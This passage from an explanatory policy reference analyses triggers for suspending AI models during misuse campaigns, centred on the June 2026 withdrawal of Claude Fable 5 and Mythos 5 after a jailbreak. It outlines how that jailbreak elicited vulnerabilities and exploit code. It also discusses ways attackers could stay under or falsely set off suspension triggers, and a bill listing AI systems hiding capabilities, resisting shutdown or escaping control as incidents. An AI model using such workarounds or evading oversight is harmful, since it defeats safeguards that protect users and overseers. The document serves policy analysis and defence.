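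The window for recovering stolen money can also close within minutes. The FBI says criminals who take over a customer's account may make 50 or more transfers to different banks at once. Britain's mandatory reimbursement rules give customers up to 13 months to claim a refund, but a refund shifts the loss to the banks without recovering the money from the criminals.

### Banks' rules for single accounts

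Banks already use growth and count triggers on individual accounts. A "velocity rule" stops or delays payments when an account sends too many of them, or too much money, within a set time. For example, a bank might hold the fourth payment to a new recipient within an hour, or any payment that takes the day's total to five times the customer's usual level. The second rule compares the account with its own past, much as the malaria alerts compared each week with the same week in other years.

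Such rules work best when criminals empty an account quickly and are less suited to scams in which customers make the payments themselves. The table uses UK Finance's totals for 2025, and most of the averages are this reference's calculations.

| Type of scam | Payments per case | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|
| Fake chief executive | 1.3 | £28,000 |
| Goods that never arrive | 1.5 | £670 |
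| Fake police or bank staff | 3.2 | £9,200 |
| Investment | 3.8 | £14,900 |
| Romance | 9.7 | £6,200 |

A rule that counts payments can't stop the typical fake-executive scam, because the victim usually makes only one. The bank has to judge that payment by its size or recipient. Romance scams involve many payments, but they may be weeks apart. UK Finance says investment scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the later, larger ones harder to detect. Each payment also raises the average that a rule would compare the next one to.

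For this reason, banks increasingly combine fixed rules with other evidence, such as changes in how a customer types or moves through an app. A UK Finance article argues that monitoring devices and transactions is no longer enough when scammers use AI to persuade customers to authorize payments themselves.

Banks publish much more about the fraud they stop than about the honest payments they interrupt. UK Finance says its members prevented 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorized fraud in 2025, but its report doesn't include a false-alarm rate. Even an accurate rule can produce many false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a rule stops 70% of fraudulent payments but also one in 1,000 honest ones. Out of a million payments, it would stop 70 fraudulent ones and about 1,000 honest ones.

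Fewer than 7% of the alerts would be genuine. A bank can accept this because a false alarm only delays one customer's payment until someone checks it. The two-week suspension in the earlier example would interrupt every honest user's work, so the company needed a 20% chance that the campaign was real.

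## Suspending a model: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone after an order from the US government, interrupting honest users' work. Most users waited more than 18 days to regain access. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The order followed the discovery of a weakness in one model's safeguards, before anyone had published a count of attacks or victims.

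### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a Tuesday. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that block hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

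Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials encouraged him to speak to the treasury secretary, which he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

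The table gives the main dates, with times in US Eastern Time.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon warns officials about the jailbreak |
| Friday 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export order |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| Friday 26 June | The government allows approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again |
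| Tuesday 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The two sides describe that Friday differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that a "national security threat" was mentioned on the 1 p.m. call but that no further details were given.

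The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. American citizens could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

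Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the government's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*). The government's stated demand on Friday, to fix the model or withdraw it, is consistent with that view.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday 16 June without an agreement. Ten days later, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline until the government lifted the remaining controls, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts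 Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the end of an 18-day standoff.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The suspension therefore resembled the plan suggested in earlier sections, to keep a model offline until a filter is ready. A scam that doubled every three days would grow 64-fold in 18 days if nothing slowed it, so leaving a model online while building a filter could allow much more harm. (The growth figures in this section are this reference's own calculations.) However, nobody has published how much of the 18 days Anthropic needed for the classifier and how much went on negotiation.

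The activation time was much shorter. Users lost access less than five hours after the letter arrived and nine hours after the 1 p.m. call. The same scam would grow by about 9% in nine hours, so a suspension with that delay would still take effect close to its best date, but it would be far too slow against a worm like Code Red.

### What triggered the order

The letter didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which describes a copy seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it understood the concern was a jailbreak. According to the full statement, reproduced in Davison's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the government had given only verbal evidence, and nobody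 had told Anthropic of any concerning jailbreak that had led to a harmful result.

The only public suggestion of actual misuse came from unnamed sources. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported this, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. Even if the suspicion was correct, one group is barely a case count, and a growth rate can't be calculated from it.

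In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, explained the decision more fully to Congress. He denied that it was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). "Dissemination" here refers to who could use the model, not how fast misuse was spreading. Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did the government's technical assessments, but the government has not published one that explains the order.

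The trigger was therefore officials' belief that people could get dangerous help from Fable 5 despite its safeguards. Acting on a discovered capability doesn't depend on victims' reports, which can be late and incomplete. Amazon's warning reached officials within two days of the release, before most victims of a hacking campaign would have noticed anything. But discovering a capability doesn't show how many people will use it, or how much harm a suspension would prevent.

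To apply the earlier decision rule, which weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm of failing to act, the government also needed to estimate the probability of an attack. A government can reasonably act on a small probability if the attack would be catastrophic, for example if it would shut down banks, but it should count only the harm that the suspension would prevent.

The case can't show whether suspending a model slows a misuse campaign, or whether suspending it early works better than suspending it late, because there is no count of misuse before, during or after the suspension. If no attacks using the jailbreak came to light during those 18 days, the suspension may have worked, or there may have been nothing for it to stop.

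### Arguments for and against the order

An administration official defended the order to Axios, saying that other models on the market didn't pose the same threat because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos. Nolan reports that officials told Politico the controls were a last resort after they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the company was "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

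Officials also had older reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model with about 50 organizations beyond a list of 111 that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted the order without being the only reason for it.

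Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning that it unlocked a specific behaviour rather than the wide range of harmful behaviours a universal jailbreak unlocks. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

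Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and agreed with the company. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders would normally ask. Anthropic says the technique amounts to asking the model to read code and fix any flaws in it. Such requests are hard to block without also blocking useful work.

The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic and Moussouris were discussing what the jailbreak had produced, whereas officials were also worried about what the underlying model could do if somebody found a better jailbreak. The first question can be tested, and Anthropic's tests (described below) support its position. The second depends on how likely a universal jailbreak was, and thousands of hours without one suggest that it wasn't imminent. In Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers later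 tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This weakens the case for the suspension, since the old safeguards were in place when the government acted.

Anthropic has argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The dispute was about the evidence and procedure for using that power.

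### What the suspension cost

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The model had been on the market for only three days, so that figure probably reflects how many people could use it rather than how many did. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. Nobody has published an estimate of the total cost, so there is no real figure to replace the £2 million a day in the scam example.

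The suspension's most distinctive harm was to people who defend computer systems. Stokel-Walker gives two examples of what they stood to lose. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in one version of Firefox. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, tested a Mythos model on its own code. The model combined several minor bugs and wrote code to check whether attackers could exploit them. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so these examples show how useful such models can be, but not how much security work the suspension stopped.

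Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that cutting off access could slow the people who find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. If so, the suspension could increase the harm it was meant to prevent. Lockdowns in the epidemic models don't have this effect, because staying at home doesn't make anyone else more infectious.

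Suspending a security tool also does more harm to defenders as a hacking campaign grows. They can do without their best tool for a week at little risk when attacks are rare, but they need it most when attacks are doubling every few days. The earlier cost models assume that a day of restriction does the same harm however large the outbreak is, so they would underestimate the harm of suspending a security tool at the height of an attack.

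The withdrawal also had a lasting effect on honest users, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. That would weaken any future trigger. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak before anyone reported an attack, and a company may hesitate to report such a finding if it expects the report to shut down its partner's product. Acting faster on weak evidence could therefore leave the government with less early evidence.

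### Whether attackers would simply move

A suspension prevents less harm when attackers can switch to another model or method, and in this case they had many alternatives. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified. All eight models it tested, including the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

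Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other companies can repeat the test, and Moussouris's reading of the report also supports it. The result applies only to the flaws described in the Amazon report. Attackers who found a universal jailbreak would have gained access to skills that Anthropic itself said no other model could match.

Anthropic itself made several of those alternatives, and the order left them online. Criminals with ordinary aims didn't need Fable 5. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model in a demonstration that week to "completely ransomware a machine".

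They could also use open-weight models, like those in the worm experiments, which anyone can download and no company can suspend. People often modify these models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. The news publication Transformer reported in November 2026 that in July, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed. That number doesn't measure how capable the models are or how many criminals use them, and it may include near-copies.

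There is no published evidence that attackers switched to other models in June. They may have had no reason to, since Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. The clearest evidence that users switch is that Zhipu moved from Fable to models with weaker safeguards during its distillation campaign. It did so without any suspension, which suggests that determined users with several accounts can change models easily.

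A small extension of the earlier scam example shows how much this matters. The suspension costs £28 million and would prevent £140 million in losses if the campaign is real and no criminals move. If a share m of the fraud moves to other models, the suspension prevents only 140(1 − m) million pounds of losses. The company should then suspend the model only if the probability that the campaign is real is at least

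28/(140(1 − m)) = 0.2/(1 − m)

With no substitution, this gives the original 20%. If half of the fraud moves, the threshold rises to 40%. If 80% moves, it reaches 100%, and even a company that is certain of the threat gains nothing from a suspension. (This calculation is this reference's own.)

When some criminals switch to other models, even a complete suspension only partly stops a contagious campaign, because the part that moves to those models keeps spreading. Criminals may also need a few days to adapt their tools, in which case a short suspension would prevent more misuse per day of lost access than a long one. Nobody has measured how long adapting takes.

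Honest users can switch to other systems too. Stokel-Walker warns that companies outside the United States might turn to weaker tools or rival Chinese systems, some of them harder to monitor. If attackers and defenders both switch, the original company can no longer monitor the attackers, and defenders may end up with a worse tool.

### Who can order a suspension

A company can always withdraw its own model. The US government relied on an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler told Congress that the letters, unlike licence applications, don't necessarily go through review by several departments.

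Using such a letter against an online service was new, and its legal basis is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The government has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology alone is not a release.

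The government could reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would be enough, since the rules also exclude finished software from this kind of export, even though experts can sometimes recover the original code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

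The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but it restricted foreigners from all countries. Members of Congress questioned this use of export law in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has tools to limit access to their models if they don't follow the president's June executive order. That order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release.

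The European Union has a more explicit power under Article 93 of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Under the Act's timetable, these powers applied from 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the Fable suspension began. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which could take too long when misuse is spreading fast.

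California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law sets up a procedure for suspending a model during a misuse campaign.

### How fast companies must report incidents

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for a first report. The table compares these deadlines with those in the state laws and shows how much a scam that doubles every three days would grow before each one.

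| Incident | Deadline for the first report | Growth of the scam by then |
|---|---|---|
| EU code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 1.6-fold |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 3.2-fold |
| EU code: death | 10 days | 10-fold |
| EU code: serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 32-fold |
| California: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 1.3-fold |
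| California: other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 32-fold |
| New York, from January 2027: safety incidents | 72 hours | 2-fold |

These periods start when the company learns of the incident or establishes that it has occurred, so detection time comes on top of them. A regulator that relied on 15-day reports could not time a suspension against a fast-spreading scam. In June, officials learned of the jailbreak through informal calls within two days of the release.

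Many fraud campaigns would not be reportable under the California law. Its definition of a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks and theft, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. A gang that used a chatbot to write scam messages would probably fall outside the definition even if its victims lost more than $1 billion.

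### Whether any rule names a growth rate or a count

The $1 billion and 50-person limits are a kind of count, but they define which harms a company must plan for and report, and don't require anyone to suspend a model. None of these laws sets a growth rate of misuse as a trigger, and neither does the export power the US government used in June.

AI companies' own safety frameworks base their safeguards mostly on capabilities. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all called for stronger safeguards once a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone build a biological weapon. None of those versions required the company to withdraw a public model once reported misuse passed a set number or grew at a set rate. OpenAI's training pauses later in 2026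 didn't involve withdrawing public access either.

Anthropic proposed something closer to a misuse trigger when it restored Fable 5. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
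- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can find or obtain it.

The last two criteria are meant to predict how quickly misuse could spread, and they resemble the two rates of adoption in the Bass model. A company can assess them on the day it learns of a jailbreak, without waiting for victim reports. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic says it would start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It doesn't say that these would include a suspension, and its proposal contains no numerical cut-offs.

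The Amazon jailbreak shows why all four criteria matter. If the technique was as simple as Anthropic described, it would probably score high for ease and could have spread quickly among users. But if Anthropic's tests are right, it would score low for capability gain, because attackers could already get the same help from at least eight other models. A trigger based only on how fast a jailbreak could spread would have classed this one as an emergency.

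## Where the epidemic results carry over and where they fail

A trigger has to account for more than how fast misuse can spread. The table compares the main cases from earlier sections on six relevant factors.

| Case | What spreads | Doubling time | Reporting lag | Does the pool run down? | Who bears a restriction's cost? | Does the spreader adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | A virus | About 3 days without restrictions | About 11 days | Yes, while immunity lasts | Everyone under lockdown | Only through new variants |
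| Code Red | A program | 23 minutes | About a minute with monitors | Yes | Users of the filtered traffic | Only if someone rewrites it |
| Slammer | A program | 7 seconds | About a second with monitors | Yes | Users of the filtered traffic | Only if someone rewrites it |
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | Operators' work through a target list | Unknown | None for requests, longer to recognize misuse | No, operators can add targets | Every user of a suspended model | Yes |
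| Distillation campaign of 2026 | Use of newly bought accounts | Perhaps 2 days at the end | None for requests, longer to recognize misuse | No, while accounts are for sale | Every user of a suspended model | Yes |
| AI-enabled fraud | A method, among criminals | Unknown | Days to years | Slowly, if at all | Every user of a suspended model | Yes |

COVID-19 and the two worms have measurable doubling times because each case directly produces others. For hacking and fraud, the doubling time is unavailable or unreliable, and criminals can change it by working faster or slower.

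### Which reasons for waiting still hold

The advice to wait until active cases are near their peak applies only if a campaign uses up its own supply of victims. In the earlier example of a scam with R0 = 2 and a pool of one million people, growth has fallen to 55% of its starting rate by the time 225,000 people have become victims. If 100 million people could fall for the same scam, those 225,000 would be 0.2% of the pool, and growth would still be above 99% of its starting rate. A company that waited for the fastest rise would be waiting for 22.5 million victims. (All calculations in this section are this reference's own.)

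The advice could still hold for a small, closed group. A scam that spreads through hijacked accounts among the 50,000 members of an online forum might reach most of them within weeks, and members who learned to recognize it would no longer be susceptible. But a company would be unlikely to suspend a model worldwide to protect one forum.

An outbreak resumes from a lower level after a complete lockdown. But operators who expand by buying accounts keep their money, tools and target lists during a suspension, so they may resume at the old level or above it.

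Waiting for the peak also makes sense only if the restriction has to end before anything better is available. Suppose a scam has 100 new victims a day and doubles every three days, victims gain no immunity, and a filter will be ready in two weeks. Without a suspension, there will be about 10,600 more victims before the filter arrives. Suspending access completely for those two weeks prevents all of them.

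If the company can suspend the model for only one week, it gains nothing by waiting for more victims. The scam claims about 1,750 victims whether the suspension falls in the first week or the second, provided the scam resumes where it left off. If some criminals give up during the suspension, the first week is better.

One remaining good reason to wait is that investigators may need time to confirm that the campaign is real and find out which model the criminals use.

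The policy of holding cases at a capacity limit also changes if a scam's targets are practically unlimited. The company can't gradually relax the restriction and has to keep it in place until a filter is available.

Results that don't depend on immunity carry over better. These include the delay formula and the distinction Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues draw between restricting infected people and restricting everyone.

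### A trigger that uses both measures

The number of victims keeps growing between when a case occurs and when a suspension takes effect, so a count trigger needs a correction for growth. The trigger below is original to this reference and adds activation time to the relation that Parag and colleagues use for late and incomplete reports.

Let H be the highest acceptable number of new victims per day, ρ the reporting fraction and r the growth rate. L is the total delay, meaning the reporting lag τ plus the activation time A. On the day of the decision, the number of reports equals ρe^(−rτ) times the true number of new victims. That true number will grow by a factor of e^(rA) before the suspension takes effect, so it must be no higher than He^(−rA) when the company decides. Multiplying the two gives the number of daily reports at which to act:

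trigger = Hρe^(−rL)

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 new victims a day, 5% of victims report the scam, and the total delay is ten days. If cases were not growing, the trigger would be 50 reports a day. The table shows how growth lowers the trigger.

| | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger with a ten-day delay | 19 reports a day | 1.6 reports a day |
| Total reports by then | About 190 | About 5 |
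| 95% range for the estimated doubling time | 6 to 8 days | 1 to 6 days |
| Trigger with a three-day delay | 37 reports a day | 18 reports a day |

A company that used 19 reports a day as the trigger for both campaigns would let the faster one reach about 12,000 new victims a day, 12 times the ceiling.

The figure of 1.6 is correct but hard to use. The company would have to act after about five reports, and five reports can't show how fast a campaign is growing. If their dates suggest a doubling time of two days, the true value could easily be one day or six. Putting those values back into the formula gives triggers that range from one report every three weeks to 16 reports a day. (The ranges assume steady growth and victims who report independently.)

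The company could instead assume the fastest plausible growth until it has enough reports to measure the actual rate. But if it assumed a two-day doubling time and the campaign really doubled every seven days, it would act 25 days too early. That may be acceptable for a mild restriction, such as a limit on new accounts, but not for a suspension.

Shortening the delay is more useful than refining the estimate. Cutting the delay from ten days to three raises the trigger for the faster campaign from 1.6 reports a day to 18, by which point the company would have about 50 reports. Live warnings from banks could shorten the reporting lag, and a company can shorten the activation time by preparing its suspension procedure in advance.

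The ceiling can be set at the number of new victims a day at which a suspension covers its daily cost. In the earlier example, a suspension that stops all spread does so at 5,000 new victims a day, or 500 reports a day if one victim in ten reports the scam. The trigger must be lower because cases keep growing until the suspension takes effect. With a three-day doubling time, a week's reporting lag and the nine hours that the June suspension took to activate, it falls to about 90 reports a day.

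The formula assumes that growth stays constant during the delay and stops as soon as the suspension begins. Like other count triggers, it also needs a reliable estimate of the reporting fraction.

### How many victims a week's suspension averts

Fast growth makes a campaign harder to catch in time, but it also makes stopping it more valuable. Suppose a campaign has 100 new victims a day, and a suspension holds it at that rate for a week, for a total of 700. If the daily number would otherwise have doubled every seven days, the week's total would have been about 1,010, so the suspension averts about 310. If it would have doubled every two days, the total would have been about 2,980, so the suspension averts about 2,280.

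At the earlier figures of £2 million a day for the suspension and £400 per victim, a week's suspension costs £14 million, as much as 35,000 victims lose. The table shows how many new victims a day the campaign must already have for the suspension to pay for itself within the week. "Substitution" means that a share of the campaign moves to other models and keeps growing there, and "rebound" means that criminals defraud some of the spared victims after the suspension ends.

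| Assumption | Averted from 100 a day, 7-day doubling | Averted from 100 a day, 2-day doubling | Break-even level, 7-day doubling | Break-even level, 2-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution or rebound | 310 | 2,280 | 11,300 a day | 1,540 a day |
| 50% substitution | 155 | 1,140 | 22,600 a day | 3,080 a day |
| 50% substitution and 50% rebound | 77 | 570 | 45,200 a day | 6,150 a day |
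| 80% substitution | 62 | 455 | 56,500 a day | 7,690 a day |
| No substitution or rebound, a tenth of the cost | 310 | 2,280 | 1,130 a day | 154 a day |

The break-even level is about seven times as high for the slower campaign, so case count alone is a poor guide to the benefit of a restriction. The harm to honest users matters just as much, since a restriction that does a tenth of the harm is worth starting at a tenth of the level.

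These figures leave out the benefit after the week ends, which can be much larger. The campaign resumes at 100 victims a day, but without the suspension it would have reached 200 a day at the slower rate or about 1,130 at the faster one. If a filter arrives a week later, the suspension has averted about 1,320 victims at the slower rate and 33,000 at the faster. At the faster rate, the benefit nearly equals the suspension's cost even from a start of 100 victims a day. Without a filter, the suspension may only delay much of this harm.

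### Attackers who know the trigger

Unlike a virus, which doesn't respond to the rule that starts a lockdown, criminals who know or guess a company's trigger can plan around it, either by staying below it or by setting it off on purpose.

Suppose a company suspends a model only if reported misuse doubles within a week. A group whose victims double every eight days never meets that condition, yet it goes from 10 new victims a day to 1,000 in under eight weeks. Under the combined trigger, the company would suspend the model at 21 reports a day. The threshold is higher for slower growth, but never above 50.

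The group could still stay just below the ceiling indefinitely, defrauding almost 1,000 people a day, or about 365,000 a year. The company therefore has to keep banning accounts and improving its filters while the daily count is below the ceiling.

Attackers can also keep each count low by splitting a campaign across accounts, models or companies, so defenders have to add up related incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. One criterion groups incidents that share a root cause. This grouping made it possible to catch a wave of sexualized deepfakes that thousands of unconnected users made with the chatbot Grok, at about 6,700 images an hour, though each image might have seemed minor by itself. Companies would have to share data to add up incidents across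 their systems.

The opposite danger is a false surge. A rival, an extortionist or a hacking group that wants defenders to lose their best tool could stage misuse or submit false reports. The combined trigger is easiest to fool when case counts are low, because a few reports can look like fast growth, and fast growth lowers the number of cases needed to restrict access.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a similar problem with the stop button on an escalator. Anyone can press it without cause, and the sudden stop can injure riders. But in an accident in Massachusetts in February 2026, people walked past a trapped man for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button. Making a trigger harder to misuse may also make it too hard to use when it is needed.

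News coverage can unintentionally cause a surge in reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one case in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline presented the post as a study. To separate real growth from increased attention, the paper compares incident reports with the volume of Google searches on the subject.

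For a full suspension, a company could require evidence that is hard to fake, such as a bank's confirmation of a payment that matches activity in the company's own logs. Checking this evidence adds to the delay in the formula. If a campaign doubles every two days, each extra day of checking lowers the trigger by about 30%.

Keeping the exact trigger secret makes it harder to game, but outsiders then have more trouble seeing whether the company followed its own rule. A company could publish the ceiling and say who decides while keeping its detection methods private.

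### Staged responses

*Deployment Corrections* (2023) describes restrictions ranging from blocking individual users to shutting a model down for everyone. Between these extremes, a company can limit how many requests users send, filter outputs, remove features or prohibit certain uses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds options such as restricting what AI agents can do or freezing the systems that customers use to retrain a model.

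The table arranges some of these measures by how many honest users they affect. The triggers are this reference's own suggestions.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ban accounts and revoke stolen keys | Suspected attackers and users banned by mistake | Evidence against the account, whatever the case count |
| Limit requests or check identity on new accounts | New users | A few credible reports, assuming fast growth |
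| Block one capability | Users who need it | A confirmed method of misuse |
| Suspend the model except for approved users | Most users | The combined trigger, with verified reports |
| Suspend the model for everyone | All users, including defenders | The combined trigger, if attackers can also use approved accounts |

Approving users in advance would have reduced the harm to defenders in June 2026, when approved organizations waited two weeks to regain access to Claude Mythos 5. *Deployment Corrections* recommends preparing lists of approved users beforehand, along with backup systems for customers such as emergency services.

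It also gives a hypothetical example in which a list wouldn't be enough. Criminals use a leaked model to get around another company's filters. That company considers keeping approved customers online but decides to remove all access, because the criminals could hack those customers' accounts and continue from there.

*Deployment Corrections* suggests automatic triggers where failures happen quickly and human decisions where a case needs careful thought. It warns that a shutdown can break customers' products and lead those customers to switch to competitors, and that companies may become less willing to withdraw models as more customers depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many customers relied on either.

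The milder measures can also take too long if the company tries them one at a time. Suppose it tries three in turn, none works, and reports take ten days to show each failure. In those 30 days, a campaign that doubles every seven days grows about 20-fold. One that doubles every two days grows more than 30,000-fold, if it doesn't run out of targets. When growth is fast compared with the reporting lag, the company should start several measures at once and skip any that are unlikely to work.

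An AI company can tell from its own records within hours whether misuse of its model has fallen, but it needs reports from banks, victims or other AI companies to know whether the criminals have moved elsewhere.

A company's controls may also leave part of an attack running. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent, including the model, the agent's connections to other services and the server that runs its program. If a company stops the model from answering, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the company cuts off one service, the program may try another.

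### Proposals for AI emergency triggers

Most proposed laws would use serious harm or loss of control as the trigger rather than growth. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown after a "covered incident". These incidents include an AI system interfering with a shutdown, hiding capabilities from monitors, escaping human control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer or operator didn't intend.

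If each victim loses $500, a scam causes $100 million in damage once it has 200,000 victims. If the number of victims doubles every three days, the scam would then be adding about 46,000 a day, and the developer would still have 15 days to report the incident. It is also unclear whether the bill covers ordinary fraud, because the developer doesn't intend its model to write scam messages, but the model would be doing what its user asked.

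The bill's provisions on staged measures could take effect earlier. Under them, the Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow, restrict or suspend a model when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. The Secretary would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company could ask for a review within 48 hours of an emergency order and would get a decision within five days, but would have to comply in the meantime.

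Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu's bill was still in committee in late November and that he wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

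Existing rules rarely provide for an emergency stop. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping a system or service in only seven. Even those often let the regulated company decide whether the condition for stopping has been met. Perez found just two risk-based triggers that don't depend on the company's judgement. South Korea's is imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam's is a government finding that a system already in use before its law took effect poses a risk of serious harm. None of the 40 fully specifies when a stopped system may resume.

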